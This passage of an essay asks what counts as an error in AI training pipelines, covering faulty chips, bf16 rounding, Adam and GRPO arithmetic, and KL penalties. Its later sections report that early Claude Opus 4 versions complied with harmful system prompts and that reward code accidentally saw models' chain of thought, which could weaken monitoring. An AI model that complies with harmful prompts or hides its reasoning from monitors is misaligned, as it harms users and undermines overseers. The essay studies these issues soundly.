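Ma and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, studied real hardware faults rather than simulated ones. They compared 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests with 15 healthy ones. A compiler fixed the order of every instruction, so all the healthy servers gave the same result for the same computation. The researchers could therefore attribute any difference on a faulty server to its hardware. They trained identical models on a faulty server and a healthy one at the same time and compared them at three levels.

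| Comparison | How they kept earlier errors out | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each attention or feed-forward block | Replaced the faulty node's output with the healthy node's after each block | Few values differed on most nodes, but some were wrong by more than 100 times the correct value |
| Gradient for one training step | Replaced the faulty node's weights after each step | The difference was at most 5.1% of the gradient's size |
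| Whole training run | Made no replacements | Losses in pretraining were nearly identical, while the weights drifted apart |

The faults were intermittent. Three of the 15 nodes made no errors in the first comparison, and in the third comparison, one node matched its healthy partner exactly until step 450.

Ma and colleagues also adapted an existing model, Mistral-7B, to six question-answering tasks. On one of them, CosmosQA, the model trained on the healthy node answered 90.79% of the test questions correctly, and the models trained on most of the faulty nodes scored about the same. But on one faulty node the loss spiked near the end of training, and the model's accuracy fell to zero.

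Apart from that failure, the hardware errors changed the models no more than shuffling the training data with a different seed did. On CosmosQA, the other models from faulty nodes disagreed with the healthy node's model on at most 6.2% of the questions, while a model that Ma and colleagues trained on a healthy node with a different seed disagreed on 6.7%. We therefore cannot tell from the size of a difference whether an error caused it. A difference caused by a faulty chip is an error because the chip performed the specified computation incorrectly, whereas changing the seed changes which computation is specified.

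A tolerance could have missed most of the faulty nodes in the gradient measurements. If the noise floor were 1%, a bound like Plumbline's would be 4%. Applied to the whole gradient, that bound would have flagged only one of the 15 faulty nodes, even at each node's worst step, while a bit-by-bit comparison would have flagged all 15. The other 14 nodes had errors of 3.7% or less, and one of them had an error of about one part in 10¹⁵. Plumbline checks groups of weights separately, so it might catch an error concentrated in one group.

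However, Ma and colleagues compared the faulty chips with other chips, not with the IEEE standard. If every node had shared a flaw in the chip's design, the healthy nodes' results would still have matched, and the comparison would have missed the flaw. The researchers also ran each model entirely on one faulty node, which makes the effects easier to see than in a run where one node among thousands is faulty.

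Fault injection lets researchers control when and where errors occur, though the simulated errors may not resemble real ones. Altenbernd (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, altered the results of matrix-multiplication instructions while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Some of the errors resembled harmless rounding, while others caused NaN values, short spikes in the loss or lasting changes to the weights. *TrainSDC* (2026) argues that assessing the risk requires knowing whether a wrong value's effect fades or persists in later updates.

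Altenbernd also tested a remedy that recomputes the latest step when signs of a harmful update appear. This worked well for the intermittent faults in the experiments. But if a chip makes the same mistake every time, repeating the step on that chip will reproduce the mistake, so the engineer needs to compare its result with a second chip's. Ma and colleagues suggest a similar check for large runs, in which a spare copy of the model would repeat the work of one group of processors at each step.

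### Updates that bf16 rounds away

A chip can follow its specification exactly and still discard most of a training step. This happened in the test described earlier. AdamW updated weights stored only in bf16, and 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed did not. An AdamW update is often about as large as the learning rate, which was 5 × 10⁻⁶ in that test, so a weight of 0.02 should move to about 0.020005 or 0.019995.

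The bf16 format keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 1/64 and 1/32, the range that contains 0.02, neighbouring values are 1/8192 apart, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. An update has to exceed half that gap to change the stored weight. The update here is about one twenty-fourth of the gap, so the weight stays the same after rounding.

| Size of the weight | Gap between neighbouring bf16 values | Update needed to change the weight |
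|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.002 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.016 to 0.031 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 to 1 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |

With updates of 5 × 10⁻⁶, only weights smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude can change. If a model's weights followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, about 92% would be too large to change. This agrees with what Wen and colleagues measured, although their model's weights may have had a different distribution.

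The error from these lost updates does not average out over time. A thousand updates in the same direction should move a weight from 0.02 to 0.025, but the bf16 weight never moves, because each update starts from the same stored value and rounds back to it. Many pipelines avoid this by keeping a second copy of the weights in 32 bits. The updates add up in that copy, and after about 13 of them the bf16 weight changes too.

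Neither a tolerance nor a bitwise comparison can show whether the lost update is an error. The stored weight is within 0.025% of the value it should have, which is closer than bf16 can generally guarantee. But the change in the weight is wrong by 100%, because it should have been 5 × 10⁻⁶ and was zero. A tolerance check can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the engineer applies it to the weight or to the change. If the pipeline is deterministic, a second run will leave the same weights unchanged, so a bitwise comparison of the two runs will show no difference. The chip's arithmetic is also correct, since it returned the bf16 value nearest to the exact sum.

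The lost updates are better described as an error, unless the developers knew about the rounding and chose the learning rate with it in mind. A developer who turns on an option to save memory would normally expect it to approximate AdamW, and an optimizer that leaves most weights unchanged does not. The recipe did ask for bf16 weights, and all floating-point training loses part of each update, but the amounts are very different. For a weight of 0.02, 32-bit rounding changes an update of 5 × 10⁻⁶ by at most 0.02%, whereas bf16 rounding removes it entirely.

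A rule for calling this an error is harder to write, because it must not also reject methods that work as intended. Stochastic rounding, which DeepSeek-V4's developers use when they convert some gradients to bf16, rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. It would leave the weight of 0.02 unchanged about 96% of the time and move it by a full gap about 4% of the time. Each move would be 24 times too large, but the average change over many steps would be right. The relative error of the updates in a single step would be about 4.8 for stochastic rounding, compared with 1 for ordinary rounding when it loses every update. A rule that required updates to be correct on average over many steps would accept stochastic rounding and reject the optimizer that Wen and colleagues tested.

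## Whether a departure that does no harm, or helps, is an error

A pipeline can depart from its intended algorithm and still produce a model that nobody can distinguish from a correctly trained one. On one view, this is still an error, because nobody chose the effect and it could become harmful when someone changes a setting. On another view, a departure is an error only if it makes the model worse, because every long run contains small deviations and a team that stopped for all of them would never finish.

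### A gradient eight times too large

The double all-reduce in DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave some weights eight times their proper gradient. Under the plain update rule, those weights would move eight times too far. Under Adam, almost nothing would change. For each weight, Adam keeps two running averages,

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

and moves the weight by ηm/(√v + ε), apart from a correction in the early steps. The constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. If every gradient is eight times too large from the first step, m is eight times too large, v is 64 times too large and √v is again eight times too large. The update becomes

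η · 8m/(8√v + ε) = η · m/(√v + ε/8).

So the fault has the same effect as dividing ε by eight. The update grows by less than 0.01% for a weight with √v = 10⁻⁴, but by 78% for a weight with √v = 10⁻⁸, because the denominator falls from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.125 × 10⁻⁸.

Gradient clipping can spread the fault to the rest of the model. Suppose the pipeline scales down all gradients whenever their combined size exceeds 1, and in one step the correct gradient has size 0.3 for the affected weights and 0.7 for all the others. The combined size is √(0.09 + 0.49), or about 0.76, so the code should not clip. The fault raises the 0.3 to 2.4 and the combined size to 2.5, so the code multiplies every gradient in the model by 0.4. Adam would cancel that factor too if it were the same at every step. But in a step where the affected gradients are small enough, the code clips nothing, and that step counts 2.5 times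 as much in Adam's running averages, relative to the first step, as it should.

The cancellation also requires the fault to be present from the start. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, and a library upgrade mid-run changes it to 8. With the usual β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m reaches about 7.1 after 20 steps, while √v reaches only 1.5. The update is then nearly five times its proper size, and √v takes a few thousand steps to approach 8.

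If only harmful departures count as errors, the second all-reduce is an error in some of these runs and not in others, although the code is the same. To classify it, an engineer would need to know the optimizer, ε, the clipping limit and the step at which the fault began. Comparison with a one-processor program shows the same discrepancy, a factor of eight, in every run.

### Adam without its correction

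Adam's running averages start at zero, so both are too small in the first steps. The published method corrects this at step t by dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. The code that Google released with BERT, its 2018 language model, left out both divisions. The two omissions do not cancel. Ignoring ε, they make the update larger than Adam's by a factor of

(1 − β₁ᵗ)/√(1 − β₂ᵗ).

| Step | Size of the uncorrected update relative to Adam's |
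|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 3.2 |
| 234 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 |

Google trained BERT for a million steps and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10,000, so the omission cannot have made much difference to the original model. It mattered more in fine-tuning, the short further training that adapts an existing model to a task. RTE, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, has roughly 2,500 training examples. Three passes through them in batches of 32 take about 234 steps, and at every step the update is at least 2.2 times as large as it would be under Adam's equations.

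People who fine-tuned BERT on small tasks found that some random seeds produced models no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, identified the missing correction as one cause and found that restoring it made the results much less variable. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, found that the correction helped BERT and ALBERT, a related model, but that RoBERTa, another related model, was already stable without it. They also argued that the failures were not explained by small datasets or by the model forgetting what it had learned before, as earlier work had proposed.

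BERT's optimizer was in error at every step by the standard of Adam's equations, including the million steps in which it did no visible harm. If Google's code is the reference implementation, the corrected optimizer is the one that departs from it, and Hugging Face's library for a time included a switch that turned the correction off for people who wanted to match the original. If behaviour is the standard, the error occurred only in short runs of some models. This last standard would have helped least, because researchers had seen the behaviour all along and explained it in other ways.

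### L2 regularization under the name of weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step, which can help a model do better on new data. L2 regularization instead adds (λ/2)Σθ² to the loss, and so adds λθ to the gradient. Under the plain update rule, these are the same thing:

θ − η(g + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg.

Libraries therefore used one setting for both weight decay and L2 regularization, and kept it when they added Adam. Loshchilov and Hutter (2019), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that the two differ under Adam, because Adam divides the L2 term by √v, which is roughly the typical size of the gradient. Suppose two weights both equal 1, with λ = 0.01, and their gradients average out to zero but have typical sizes of 10 and 0.1. Weight decay shrinks each by 0.01η per step. L2 regularization inside Adam shrinks the first by about 0.001η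 and the second by about 0.1η, an unintended hundredfold difference. Their alternative, AdamW, applies weight decay separately, without dividing it by √v. On image classification, it reduced test error by about 15% relative to Adam with L2 regularization.

The old code was correct if the recipe called for an L2 penalty and wrong if it called for weight decay, which was often the name of the setting even though the code applied an L2 penalty. PyTorch kept both methods under different names, Adam and AdamW, so users can at least state which one they intend.

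The harm standard gives an odd result for Adam with L2 regularization, which for years was the best version most people had and became "worse" only when Loshchilov and Hutter built something better. A departure makes a model worse than some alternative, so this standard also needs a reference point. If that reference point is the best method anyone has found, nearly every old pipeline was in error.

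The choice between AdamW and L2 regularization also changes the effect of the eightfold gradient. AdamW shrinks the weights in a step separate from the gradient update, so the factor of eight cancels as before. With L2 regularization, if the code adds λθ after the faulty all-reduce, Adam divides λθ by a √v that is eight times too large, so the penalty has about an eighth of its intended strength.

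### The length of answers and the KL penalty

Two cases from reinforcement learning are harder to classify because the papers themselves contain the disputed arithmetic. There, a program called a reward function scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer before it averages over answers, so it divides a wrong answer's penalty by the answer's length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so wrong answers tend to grow. If two wrong answers both have a score of −1 relative to their group, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token in the short answer receives a penalty of 0.01 and each token in the long one 0.001. Liu and colleagues attributed part of the growth in answer length to this division,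 whereas many researchers had read the growth as a sign that models were learning to reason at greater length. Their version, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by length, along with a division by the spread of scores in each group. It reached similar accuracy, and wrong answers grew less.

Code that divides by the answer's length follows GRPO's published objective, so by the intended algorithm it contains no error. Liu and colleagues found the same division in several open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose published objective does not include it. In those implementations, the division is a departure. It barely changed accuracy, so a benchmark that records only accuracy would show no harm. A developer who pays for every generated token would still consider the resulting long answers a cost.

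The other case concerns a penalty that many recipes add to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. The penalty is the KL divergence,

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to output y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the earlier version gives to it. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so the code samples some outputs from the model and averages log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over them. That is a sound estimate of the divergence. In *On a Few Pitfalls in KL Divergence Gradient Estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) showed that code in a number of open-source projects then differentiates this estimate, which does not give the gradient of the divergence. When the weights change, the probability of sampling each output changes too, and the code treats the samples as fixed.

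A model with two possible outputs shows the size of the problem. Suppose it gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the earlier version gave them 0.5 and 0.5, so the divergence is 0.19. A correct penalty would lower the model's score for the first output. The table gives the average gradient with respect to that score.

| What the code differentiates | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| The exact divergence | 0.22 |
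| The sampled log(π/π_ref) | 0 |
| GRPO's sampled estimate, r − 1 − log r with r = π_ref/π | 0.30 |

With the sampled logarithm, the penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise to the updates. Someone reading the logs would see nothing wrong, since the code still reports a correct estimate of the divergence. GRPO's estimate moves the model in the right direction, but its average gradient is that of a different quantity, the divergence with the two models exchanged. Tang and Munos also found code that calculates the penalty token by token and ignores how an early token changes the later ones, which gives only part of the gradient.

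If the recipe is "minimise the reward loss plus the KL penalty", the sampled logarithm is clearly an error, because the average of the gradient estimates should equal the gradient of the average loss. Selsam and colleagues proved this property for Certigrad. Whether GRPO's term is an error is less clear, because its published objective contains the sampled estimate. Code that differentiates this estimate implements the formula as published but doesn't achieve its purpose.

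The missing penalty might also do no harm, or even help. Liu and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their training on mathematics, reasoning that this safeguard is unnecessary when a program checks the answers. A team whose penalty was missing without their knowledge could get results just as good. By the harm standard, that team has made no error. But they would believe, and might publish, that their model did well with a penalty, and another team that added a working one would not get the same results. In the cases of BERT and the growing answers, a detail of the arithmetic likewise led people to a wrong explanation. The risk of such false beliefs seems the best reason to call harmless departures errors, and it applies equally to departures that help.

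### Training mistakes that developers have reported

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing before release, describes early versions that complied with many kinds of harmful request when given a harmful system prompt (the top-level instructions from a developer). In one group of tests, such prompts set the model up to help sell sham medical products, and the early versions complied almost every time. When Anthropic investigated, it found that it had "mistakenly omitted the only finetuning dataset that included harmful system prompts".

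Anthropic found the omission by testing the model's behaviour, but the word "mistakenly" describes a departure from the plan for the training data. The company measured how the behaviour changed, but not how much of the change the missing dataset had caused. It did not think the omission was the only cause, and it made several other changes to the training before the final model returned to the much lower rate of earlier Claude models. If early versions had refused the harmful prompts anyway, the dataset would still have been missing, but probably nobody would have looked for it.

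The same system card describes a problem caused by data that Anthropic had not planned to exclude. Its researchers had published about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment on a fictional misaligned AI, and these ended up in Claude Opus 4's pretraining data without the system prompts that explained the fiction. An early version of the model sometimes wrote as though it had been trained by Jones Foods, a chicken company invented for the experiment. Anthropic largely removed the habit with further training and thought it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model's behaviour more broadly, but it could no longer rely on evaluations related to that experiment. The system card does not describe any rule that the pipeline broke by including the transcripts, so this was a fault in the model's behaviour and not a departure from the recipe.

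A third report, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), concerns a reward and explains why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

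GPT-5.4, which came out a few months later, used the words even more, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. The Nerdy personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so these mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared answers that used the creature words with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

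The training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without that prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred, and suggests a loop in which the model's own outputs, including those that mention goblins, become training examples for later models. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and its coding version needed an instruction not to mention the creatures.

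OpenAI writes that a single mention of a little goblin "could be harmless, even charming", and it distinguishes this habit from bugs that lower a test score and can be traced to one change. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the pipeline calculated the reward it had been given and updated the weights accordingly. But the reward did not measure what its designers wanted. In Fresco and Primiero's scheme, the mistake is therefore in the specification, and the implementation is correct.

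The goblin case is awkward for both views. Under the harm standard, the first goblins would have been acceptable, but they spread to models and settings where people found them a nuisance. The rule that any unintended departure is an error is too broad if it also covers unintended results. Nobody plans most of what a language model says, so the pipeline would be in error every time a model surprised its makers. The rule is usable only for departures from the procedure, such as a dataset mistakenly left out of the training mix.

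### Keeping error and harm apart

Safety standards already distinguish between whether something is an error and whether it does harm. In Pothon's example, a code generator writes a wrong comment, which is an error but does not affect safety. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate the possible impact of a tool's malfunction separately. A training team can likewise record a departure as an error and then estimate its effect separately.

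The harm side's practical argument still holds. A team that finds a small fault late in a long run has to decide whether to restart, and the likely damage to the model is a much better guide to that decision than the fact that a departure occurred. Most of the faulty servers that Ma and colleagues studied did no more damage than a change of seed, so training the model again on healthy chips would have made little difference. This justifies keeping the model but not continuing to use the chips, since one of the servers ruined a model trained on it.

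### Reward code with access to the chain of thought

Nobody has been able to estimate the harm separately for some of the departures that worry safety researchers most. One example involves the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers can check this reasoning, themselves or with a program, for signs that a model will misbehave. If the reward code also sees the reasoning, training may favour reasoning that looks good, which would make it weaker evidence of what the model will do. A developer who wants to rely on that evidence therefore needs a rule that the reward must not depend on the reasoning.

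*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, summarises what Anthropic has disclosed about exposing models' reasoning during training. In the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error let the reward function see the chain of thought in about 8% of episodes, an episode being one attempt at a task. The error went unnoticed long enough to affect Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, but this seems to have happened because Anthropic had no clear position on whether to avoid it.

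So the same exposure was an error for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, because it departed from what Anthropic meant to do, but probably not for Opus 4, because there was no settled rule to depart from. It could still have affected Opus 4's reasoning just as much.

Nobody has measured that effect. Redwood Research thinks that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, but guesses that the accidental exposures are not the main reason. Measuring the effect directly would be very expensive, because Anthropic would need to train a second Mythos Preview without the exposure, and probably several of each, since changing the random seed can also alter behaviour. The test episodes would be fairly cheap. If the exposure reduced the share of bad actions that a model admits to in its reasoning from 60% to 58%, about 9,500 episodes per model would usually be enough to detect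 that gap between two models.

Under the harm standard, the exposure is either not an error or an error that nobody can establish. A defender of the standard could count the loss of grounds for trusting the chain of thought as a harm. This is close to Redwood Research's complaint that safety assessments become untrustworthy if a company can't be confident that training went to plan. Broadening harm in this way is reasonable, but it concedes most of the dispute, because an unnoticed departure in any part of the training that an assessment relies on would weaken the assessment in the same way, whether or not the model got worse.

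Detecting the departure is much easier than measuring its effect. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of all samples contain a chain of thought, the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 99.98%, but at a rate of 0.01% the chance is only about 1%. For rarer faults, it proposes changing only the chain of thought in an episode and checking whether the reward changes by more than its usual variation. This is a metamorphic test, like those described earlier.

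OpenAI has since put the rule in writing. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and offers initial guidelines for it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring. A developer who adopts this guideline can call it an error when a grader is able to see that reasoning, without having to show any damage.

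Elsewhere the guidelines rank incidents of model misbehavior by severity. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi objects that an attempt should count as an incident even if it was stopped. This is the same dispute about whether harm is required, applied to the model instead of the pipeline.

OpenAI also tries to measure what the rule protects, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls monitorability and defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI evaluates it during training and before deployment. A drop in monitorability could reveal an exposure that nobody had noticed, but it could also have other causes. Redwood Research points out that models sometimes do part of their thinking in the answer itself, which graders have to see to grade it. Redwood considers this a likelier source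 of pressure on Anthropic's chains of thought than the accidents. A pipeline where this happened would still be following the rule about graders.
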